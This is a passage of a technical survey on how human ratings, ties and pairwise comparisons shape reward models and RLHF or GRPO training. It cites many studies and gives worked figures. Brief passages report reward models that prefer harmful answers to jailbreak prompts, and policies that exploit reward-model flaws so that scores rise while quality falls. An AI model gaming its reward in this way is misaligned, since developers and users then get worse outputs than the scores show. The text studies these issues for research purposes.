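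Borda voting can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, and averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the example with three raters, one of the narrow-range raters could make A win by raising its score from 4 to 5 and lowering the other score from 3 to 1.

### Predicting the whole distribution

One response to these problems is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible rewards with a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One predicts the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a bell curve for each response, and learns from comparisons using

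P(A beats B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when they are 2. The model can therefore explain inconsistent votes by widening the curves instead of moving the means together. The other version gives a probability to each of a fixed set of rewards, so it can also represent two opposing camps.

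They tested both on Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which standard applied. In the bell-curve version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variance in reward when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% with the harmlessness data alone and 53% with both. The lower figure for the combined data reflects its mix of two standards.

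Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Using the mean of the second version's distribution raised this to 32.1%, but using a value near the bottom of the distribution (its first percentile) lowered it to 13.4%. On ordinary prompts, the first-percentile method picked the more helpful response 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

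Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applied the idea to ratings. Dorka's model predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the distribution fall. Dorka then trained a policy with a reward that penalises low values more heavily:

reward = average of −e^(−*λr*)

With *λ* at 1, a response that everyone scores 3 gets −0.05, and one with equal numbers of 1s and 5s gets −0.19. The policy produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on an ordinary reward. For the college assistant, a penalty like this would favour mentioning the grant, since leaving it out earns some 2s. If a user asks for a poem, it would favour a bland one over one that half the readers love, which may not be what the developer wants.

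Models can learn to predict disagreement directly only if the dataset keeps individual ratings. HelpSteer2 originally included only aggregated scores, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. They found that ordinary reward models favour one response almost as strongly when annotators are divided as when they agree. For a regression reward model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels, the average gap between two rewards was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were sharply divided and 0.86 when most called it a tie. Their distributional models were clearly better at distinguishing pairs on which annotators were divided from pairs on which they agreed.

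Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict how people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic comments would be distributed. They also proposed an index that separates a split group from a lukewarm one:

opposition = 2 × min(*P*_low, *P*_high) × (1 − *P*_mid)

The three terms are the shares of low, high and middle ratings. A response with equal numbers of 1s and 5s scores 1, and one with only 3s scores 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual variance of the ratings was only about 0.3 to 0.45, depending on the dataset and method. The models often underestimated opposition for the comments that divided raters most.

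A wide predicted distribution can reflect the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among raters. In *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores images made from text prompts, the distribution represents the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, not the spread of annotators' ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the width of its distribution as a measure of the model's confidence, but describes it as capturing conflicting preferences too. The distinction matters because more data should reduce the model's uncertainty but not real disagreement.

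Another approach needs fewer resources. It keeps the single reward but makes the difference between two responses' rewards smaller when people are likely to disagree about them. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had a language model judge each training pair ten times and required a larger difference in reward when the vote was more lopsided. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimates of how many people would prefer each response rose from 0.572 to 0.626. The test had only 106 such prompts, and repeated judgments from one AI model may be a poor substitute for judgments from a varied group of people.

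The most flexible version so far is the diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues, which starts with random numbers and refines them into a sample of possible rewards. Its predictions for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings were 0.80 points from the real distributions, measured by how far one distribution must shift to match the other. Predicting the same overall distribution for every response gave 1.03. The model predicted separate clusters of ratings for 63% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. When Wang and colleagues used the predicted spread to mark down disputed responses, accuracy at choosing the best of 32 answers rose only from 57.6% to 57.8%.

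## How does the distortion pass through training into a model's behaviour?

Ratings shape the reward model, which then shapes the policy. Both stages change how far apart good and bad responses are, so training can undo a large distortion in the ratings or magnify a small one.

### What regression does to ratings

A regression reward model keeps its squared error low by predicting the average rating of responses that look alike to it. Suppose a network can recognise a fluent, relevant answer about stale bread but can't check the chemistry. If annotators gave such answers a 3, a 4 and a 5 equally often, the network should predict a 4 for all of them. Its predictions therefore vary less than the ratings. Once it has learned the averages,

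spread of predictions = √(share of variance explained) × spread of ratings

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the network explains 40% of the variance in ratings with a spread of 1.0, its predictions have a spread of only 0.63.

This looks like more central tendency, but some of the lost variation may be noise. The table's calculations assume that quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and that the network's inputs include everything that determines quality. They don't account for the ends of the scale.

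| Ratings | Spread of ratings | Variance explained | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Right on average, with random errors of 1 point | 1.41 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Half as far from the middle as they should be | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Half as far from the middle, with random errors of 1 point | 1.12 | 20% | 0.50 |

Random errors that average zero make the ratings vary more, but they cancel out in the averages, so the predictions keep the full spread of quality. Central tendency doesn't cancel out, so if every rating is half as far from the middle as it should be, a network that predicts the ratings perfectly will produce rewards that are half as far apart as they should be. A high share of explained variance is therefore no evidence that the rewards are uncompressed.

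Random errors increase the number of ratings the network needs to learn the averages. Near the ends of the scale, these errors also stop averaging zero.

Real networks can't detect everything that affects a response's quality, and they miss more in some responses than in others. Suppose a user asks for a proof. The network can identify the standard textbook argument, which is worth a 4, but it can't distinguish an original proof that is right (worth a 5) from one with a hidden error (worth a 1). If half of the original proofs are right, it should predict a 3 for each one. A correct original proof then gets a lower reward than the textbook argument, even if every annotator rated both accurately.

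### Turning ratings into pairs

When developers convert ratings into pairs, uniform compression of the ratings has no effect, because a 4 beats a 3 just as a 5 beats a 1. The conversion also discards the size of the gap. A Bradley-Terry reward model can recover some of it from how consistently one kind of response wins. If careful answers beat careless ones 90% of the time, the model learns a difference in reward of 2.2. If they win 60% of the time, it learns a difference of 0.4. Random errors shrink these differences, although they don't change the averages a regression model learns. Reversing one label in ten would reduce the 90% to 82%, and the difference from 2.2 to 1.5.

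Central tendency affects the pairs mainly by producing more ties, which many developers drop. Out of 10,000 random pairs, they would keep about 7,300 from the even-handed rater in the threshold model, but only 5,800 from the rater with central tendency. The rater with central tendency ties nearly all pairs in which both responses come from the best fifth, so dropping ties would leave very few training examples of an excellent response beating a good one.

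Developers sometimes discard close pairs even when annotators chose a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference but trained only on pairs given the top two grades, "significantly better" and "better", and treated those two as the same.

### Labels between a win and a loss

Liu and Pan's team propose keeping the ties and the grades. Each pair gets a label *z* between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

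loss = −*z* log P(A beats B) − (1 − *z*) log P(B beats A)

When *z* is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A tie gets 0.5, or half a win for each response, so the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. If "slightly better" gets 0.75, the loss is smallest when A's reward is higher by 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance of winning, so training stops pushing the rewards apart at that point. To give the grades this meaning, the team suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

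They tested the idea on a public dataset of 80,000 pairs, using a strong reward model to simulate labels with different numbers of levels. They then trained two small reward models on the labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
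| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On pairs similar to the training data, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy.

In a second experiment, the team fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of them with ties. When between a quarter and three quarters of the pairs were ties, accuracy on similar pairs rose slightly, from 93.6% to about 95% for Gemma. Results on RewardBench were mixed. Gemma's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied, but fell to 82.4% with three quarters tied. Training failed when every pair was a tie, because a model can fit ties perfectly by giving every response the same reward. Tied pairs therefore seem worth keeping as long as there are also many pairs with a clear preference.

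However, the simulated labels were right on average by design, and the method assumes that real labels are too. Suppose 80% of people would prefer A, and annotators can choose a win for A (1), a tie (0.5) or a loss (0). If 60% choose a win and 40% choose a tie, the average label is 0.8, which satisfies the assumption. If caution leads 70% to choose a tie and only 30% to choose a win, the average falls to 0.65, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.6 instead of 1.4.

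Dropping the ties distorts the difference in the other direction. A model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 shows this. It adds a number *λ*, which is larger when raters are more reluctant to pick a winner:

P(A beats B) = e^(*r*_A) / (e^(*r*_A) + *λ*e^(*r*_B))

In the table, the true difference in reward is 0.69, so A would win two thirds of the time if ties were impossible.

| Raters | A wins | Tie | B wins | Difference learned if ties are dropped | Difference learned if ties count as half a win |
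|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly decisive (*λ* = 2) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Cautious (*λ* = 5) | 29% | 62% | 9% | 1.15 | 0.39 |

Cautious raters pick a winner mostly when they have a strong impression, so counting only the pairs they decide makes A look further ahead than it is. Counting ties as half a win makes A look too close to B. Fitting *λ* along with the rewards would recover the 0.69 if the model of ties is correct. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider fitting *λ* unnecessarily complicated, because a reward model only has to capture the overall trend in people's preferences. That is reasonable if raters are equally cautious about everything, since A stays ahead in every case. If they are more cautious about some topics than others, the reward gaps will be too small or too large depending on the topic.

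### Choosing the best of several responses

Whether the size of the gaps matters depends on how developers use the rewards. The simplest use is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for picking good responses can distort the true rewards in any way that preserves their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, add that a perfectly accurate ranking is always optimal for best-of-*n*.

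Ties still make selection less effective. Suppose a system picks the best of 16 responses according to one of the raters from the threshold model, choosing at random among those tied for the top score. With the rater's unrounded impressions, the chosen response would be 1.77 standard deviations better than average. With the even-handed rater's scores on the five-point scale, it would be 1.60 better, and with the scores of the rater with central tendency, 1.46. Rounding and central tendency together therefore remove about a sixth of the benefit of selection.

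One remedy is to ask an AI judge several times and add up its scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* with a generative reward model from DeepSeek. The model writes its own principles for judging a prompt, critiques the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10. The total of 32 scores can take 289 values instead of ten. Averaging the scores would work equally well, because the benefit comes from the finer steps and the cancelling of errors. Average accuracy over a set of reward-model benchmarks was 67.9% with one sampled judgment, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32.

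That comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit. The single judgment was less accurate partly because the model sampled its words at random. When the model always wrote the most likely next word, one judgment reached 69.9% accuracy, only 1.1 points below the result for 32 judgments. Training a second model to discard poor critiques helped more, raising accuracy to 72.8%. None of these results show how training on the summed scores affects a policy.

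### Training with a penalty

The size of the gaps between rewards matters in standard RLHF, which includes a penalty of strength *β*. The ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*), so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling *β*. A developer who halves *β* cancels this compression, and one who chooses *β* by trying several values may cancel it without knowing that the ratings were compressed.

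This doesn't work if ratings are compressed more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the better of two responses deserves a reward 1 point higher, both for chat and for proofs, but raters are unsure about proofs and their cautious ratings halve the gap. The table shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better response.

| Penalty | Chat (gap of 1) | Proofs (gap of 0.5) |
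|---|---|---|
| *β* = 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| *β* = 0.25 | 54.6 | 7.4 |

If 7.4 is the right amount, *β* should be 0.5 for chat and 0.25 for proofs. With a single *β*, the policy either learns too little about proofs or moves too far on chat and can exploit flaws in the reward model.

Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that rewards have the same scale across prompts. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model applies to responses to the same prompt, so one reward model has to do the job of a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does no harm, because it cancels out. But the gap between two responses' rewards depends on how consistently raters prefer one of them, so gaps will be smaller where raters are less consistent.

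Larger gaps are not always better, though. To discourage extreme rewards, Hong and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the sum of the rewards in each training batch close to zero. Policies trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40% shorter on one benchmark and won 7% more often.

Compressed rewards can also make training slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as

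(variance of the rewards)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over responses the policy is likely to write. Halving all the gaps cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises this lower bound by about 60%. Rescaling the rewards would fix a uniform squeeze, so for their experiments Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale first. They treated one strong reward model as the true standard of quality. They then made a version of it that ranked every response identically but separated them less, with a variance of 0.11 instead of 0.26.

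A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its own responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the inaccurate models worked better than the true standard. With longer training, true quality under the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and could decline. Across the six reward models, excluding the true standard, improvement after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six models, one of which was built to have low variance. But the experiment does show that a reward model can rank responses perfectly on a benchmark and still be a poor choice for a short training run.

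### When each prompt has its own scale

Many recent recipes use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm converts their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Here are three groups of four responses, scored from 1 to 10.

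| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | 3.25 | 3.90 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | none |

The first two groups have identical advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any uniform compression of the rewards within a group, so it also solves the problem of chat and proofs, which a single *β* couldn't. But it also pushes the policy as hard towards a response that is barely better as towards one that is far better. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses per group, the division preserves only which one had the higher reward.

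The order in which a reward model ranks responses therefore matters a great deal. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, notes that when a reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, GRPO pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Bunched scores make such mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge gives an 8 to 90% of the responses to a prompt and a 7 to the rest, and the policy writes eight responses. In 43% of groups, all eight get an 8 and the policy learns nothing. In another 38%, exactly one gets a 7, and its advantage is −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. If the judge gave that 7 by mistake, the policy learns to avoid a good response as strongly as if the judge had given it a 1.

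Averaging across people can cause the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend lists of items, with each item's reward equal to the share of people who had named it. If one list in a group includes an item that one of 40 people named, and the other lists score zero, that item gets the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run with these averaged rewards broke down after about 850 steps. This did not happen with a different model trained with a control on list length, and the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

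If a developer combines a bunched score with another reward, such as whether a solution works, dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't restore the score's influence. *Correct Is Not Enough* points out that the other reward then determines almost all of the advantages.

A developer can also subtract the group average without dividing by the group's standard deviation, as *Olmo 3* does. The best response then gets an advantage of 0.75 in the first group and 6.75 in the second. This is better if a given gap in the judge's scores means the same thing for every prompt. If it doesn't, the uneven compression of the scores carries over into the advantages again. *Many Right Answers* also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids magnifying a single vote, but dividing by each group's own standard deviation worked better for its two-billion-parameter model.

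### Training on ranks and win rates

If GRPO mostly uses the order of the responses, it may be better to give it the order directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with a text-to-image model in *Pref-GRPO*. When they trained the model on ordinary scores, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark pictures. They blame an "illusory advantage", in which the scores within a group were so close that dividing by their standard deviation turned trivial differences into large advantages.

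Their alternative compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. They also calculated win rates from the original scores to separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a new judge.

| Reward | Score on a test of following the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| Scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
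| Win rates from a judge that compares pairs | 69.46 |

Converting the scores to win rates gained 0.70 points, and using a judge that compares images directly gained another 5.14. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from better judgments, though the win rates alone reduced the drift towards dark pictures. The method still scored 67.92 when the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random. With eight images per group, the comparisons increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

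Wang and colleagues' explanation for the gain from win rates is less convincing. They say it helps that win rates are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation in both cases, so the advantages have the same overall spread. Converting scores into win rates also turns a trivial difference into a full win. A more likely reason for the gain is that win rates limit the influence of one unusual image. In a group of eight, a single outlier can have an advantage of 2.65 with scores, while the top image's advantage is only 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties.

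In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) used the ranks of responses to train language models. They gave the best response in each group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and spaced the rest evenly between them. The experiments covered summarising, chat and following instructions, with policies of up to eight billion parameters. GPT-5 compared the largest policy's summaries with those of a policy trained by ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps, and preferred the rank-trained policy's summaries 52% to 61% of the time. For chat, the range was 46% to 59%. The rank-based method also matched GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps.

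Some of that speed may come from taking bigger steps. With eight responses per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under *GOPO*'s formula and 1 under GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their policies move away from the starting point faster. *GOPO*'s formula also gives every response a different rank. That suits a reward model that outputs long decimals, but if a judge gave all eight responses a 7, the formula would still assign them advantages from −2 to 2 in an arbitrary order. Giving tied responses the same rank would avoid this problem with whole-number scores.

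Another approach is to have the judge rank all the responses at once. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) had a judge assess eight responses to each of 500 prompts, four times. The variance of a response's reward across the four repeats averaged 0.026 when the judge scored each response separately and 0.016 when it ranked the correct responses together. This suggests that ranking responses together makes rewards more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. The variance could also be lower because the method uses a narrower range of rewards.

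### Is a direct rating a poor reward?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared policies trained on a direct rating with policies trained on detailed criteria. They used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For the direct rating, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. Other versions gave it a reference answer or a list of criteria written for that prompt. The table shows how the trained policies did on 1,000 medical conversations from a benchmark that grades responses against criteria written by doctors.

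| What the judge received | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by AI with a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all five versions the judge gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so this result is not strong evidence against that scale. The versions differed in how much information the judge was given about what a good answer should contain, and a reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the largest gain. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge mark each criterion as met or not met, then adding up the weights of those met, which allows many more than ten different rewards. Overall, this worked less well than asking for one rating with the criteria in view.

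The benchmark favours policies trained on criteria, because it also uses criteria. On a multiple-choice science test, the best version beat the direct rating by only 7% in relative terms. The study did not count ties, so the direct ratings may well have been bunched. Still, the results suggest that a developer whose judge gives everything a 7 should tell it what a good answer contains before considering a change of scale.

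## Are pairwise comparisons a better source than ratings?

A developer whose raters keep to the middle of the scale could take the scale away and ask them only which of two responses is better. The argument for doing so is much older than reward models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a comparison as a contest between two noisy impressions, in which people choose whichever item impresses them more. The simplest version of this model is

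P(A beats B) = Φ((*q*_A − *q*_B) / *σ*)

where *q* is latent quality, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The Bradley-Terry formula has almost the same shape.

A rater can choose the better of two responses without deciding where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, so Thurstone's formula for pairwise comparisons has no cut points. In the threshold model, the rater with central tendency gives equal scores to 93% of pairs from the best fifth of responses. If asked to compare them, the same rater could pick a winner in every pair, although noise would make some choices wrong.

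However, comparisons don't remove every cause of central tendency. A rater who scores a plain answer above a better proof because they can barely follow the proof would sensibly choose the plain answer in a comparison too. Comparisons help with differences in how people use a scale, but not with a rater's lack of knowledge.

### How much less noisy must a comparison be?

Two ratings show which item is higher, but a choice between the items doesn't reveal their ratings. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out that this guarantees ratings are at least as informative only if people compare by scoring each item and checking which score is higher. They tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers to give either numbers or comparisons.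 They then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
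| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Workers made fewer errors in all seven tasks when they compared items than when they entered numbers. Comparing was also faster, partly because it took one choice per pair instead of two numbers. But the two tasks most like rating an AI's response, the taglines and the search results, had some of the smaller gaps in errors. Those tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. The large gaps came from tasks such as guessing distances, where people have to use a unit they may have little feel for.

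Fewer errors per judgment do not settle the matter, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately the best possible method could estimate the quality of *d* items from *n* judgments. With ratings, the average squared error is

*d* × (noise in a rating)² / *n*

The error shrinks with *n* in the same way for comparisons as for ratings, but for comparisons it also depends on how far apart the items are. More data therefore reduces the error in both formats without changing which is better. Comparisons are better only if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings, and the proof gives only loose bounds on how much less noisy they must be.

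For a rough estimate, assume that a rater's impressions are equally noisy in both formats and that ratings aren't rounded. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a comparison then carries 64% as much information about the difference as two ratings do. The two formats would be equally informative if comparing reduced the noise by about a fifth. If one response is so much better that it wins 98% of the time, a comparison carries only 13% as much information, because another predictable win reveals little about the size of the gap. Rounding ratings to a five-point scale would reduce their information and make comparisons more attractive.

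Shah and colleagues also used judgments from five workers at a time to estimate the true answers for three of the tasks. For distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For misspellings, where the two formats were about equally noisy, scores had a slightly lower squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons recovered the order better (a rank correlation of 0.277 against 0.129). They advise collecting a few judgments in each format on items whose true values are known, and measuring the noise before choosing a format. A developer could do this with responses that experts have already assessed.

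### What a badly calibrated score still reveals

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can be informative beyond their order even when we can't trust how people use a scale, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Suppose A is better than B. A lenient reviewer would give A a 9 and B a 7, and a strict one would give A a 4 and B a 3. Each reviewer scores only one of the two, chosen at random, and we don't know which reviewer is lenient.

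Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Picking the higher score is no better here, because it is right only when the lenient reviewer happens to get A. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + *w*) / 2

where *w* grows with the gap between the scores, for example gap / (1 + gap).

| Assignment | Scores | Chance of picking A |
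|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer gets A | A: 9, B: 3 | 92.9% |
| Lenient reviewer gets B | A: 4, B: 7 | 12.5% |

The average is 52.7%, a little better than guessing. The method works because both reviewers would score A above B. A leads by 6 points in one assignment and trails by 3 in the other, and its lead is always larger than its deficit, however oddly the reviewers use the scale. Wang and Shah also prove that the random element is essential, because no fixed rule can guarantee an improvement on guessing.

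The proof requires each reviewer to give the better item a strictly higher score. Bunched ratings often break this condition, and if both reviewers would give both items a 3, the advantage disappears. Wang and Shah were thinking of careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and that ranking is often faster. The result gives developers a reason to keep scores they already have, but little reason to collect scores instead of comparisons.

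### Do people agree more when they compare?

The first careful test in machine learning found that people agreed no more when comparing than when rating. If private scales were the main problem with ratings, comparisons should have produced more agreement. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected judgments of 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen students rated them from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared them in pairs, with the option of no preference. The table shows agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

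| Judgments included | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, after per-rater standardisation | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The ratings in the last two rows are also standardised, which helped because some students were harsher or used a narrower range than others. Comparisons offer no equivalent correction for, say, a student who cares more about fluency than accuracy. The third row is less impressive than it looks, because Kreutzer and colleagues used a different cut-off for each format, keeping eight of the 16 raters in one and five of the 14 in the other. When the students judged the same items twice, they were more consistent in comparisons than in ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

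A recent test with experts favours comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings matched more closely when they used comparisons, scoring 0.795 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.697 for ratings.

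The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for the score levels throughout. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. But these differences can't fully explain the result, because a person's harshness doesn't affect the ranking made from their own ratings. Ties and noise must account for much of the rest. When Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's ratings into winners and ties, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% when the experts compared the paintings directly.

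The comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings about seven. Each painting appeared in roughly 24 comparisons per expert, so the comparison rankings are based on far more judgments of each painting. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equalised, but they did not equalise the hours. For the same money, they could have bought ratings from about 15 times as many experts.

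The extra time comes from ranking 50 items at once. Reward-model datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so one comparison replaces two ratings. The experts' median times were 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per painting, which suggests that comparing a single pair takes no longer than rating both items. Annotators also have to spend time reading both responses in either format.

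The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Translation itself doesn't seem to be the reason, since Zhao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Song and colleagues in which annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one.

### How often do the two formats disagree?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the response with the higher rating was also the one preferred in a direct comparison. People and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, from 1 to 7. Independently of those ratings, people and GPT-3.5 also compared the same responses in pairs, choosing the better one or calling the two equal.

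| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagree on about 60% of pairs, but usually because one gives a tie and the other a winner, rather than because they pick opposite winners. Ratings produced ties more often than comparisons did, in 40.8% of pairs versus 30.9% for people and 57.4% versus 47.1% for GPT-3.5. This fits the usual bunching of ratings, since about 80% were above the midpoint of 4 and GPT-3.5 mostly gave 5s and 6s.

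The low rate of opposite winners is only partly reassuring, because many pairs had a tie in at least one format and so couldn't have opposite winners. When both formats had a winner, it was the same one in only 66% of pairs for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain most of this. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring people's ratings against their comparisons by the same rule gives 63.1%, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person.

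GPT-3.5's ties also mean something different from a person's. Bansal and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Many of these "ties" therefore reflect a preference for whichever response came first or second.

Pairs with conflicting verdicts tended to be closer in quality, as we would expect if noise caused the conflicts. But Bansal and colleagues also think that people attend to different things in each format. In one example, the annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated responses marked it down for being dense. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring density, so it is hard to know which way the effect usually goes.

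### Which format trains the better reward model?

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 new prompts. When the judges compared responses directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When the judges rated each response separately, the gains over using no reward model were 5 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons.

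Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in the same format. The model trained on comparisons was ahead when evaluated with comparisons, but the two models were roughly level when evaluated with ratings, so the evidence for that half of the claim is weak. The difference there was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance because, with 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points. Comparisons also cost more to collect, $600 against $150, so the test doesn't show which format is the better use of a fixed budget.

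Ratings worked better than comparisons in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment. They trained a regression reward model on the students' standardised ratings and a Bradley-Terry reward model on the comparisons. On new translations, the correlation between the reward and a standard measure of accuracy was 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparisons model. They then used each reward to train a translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons.

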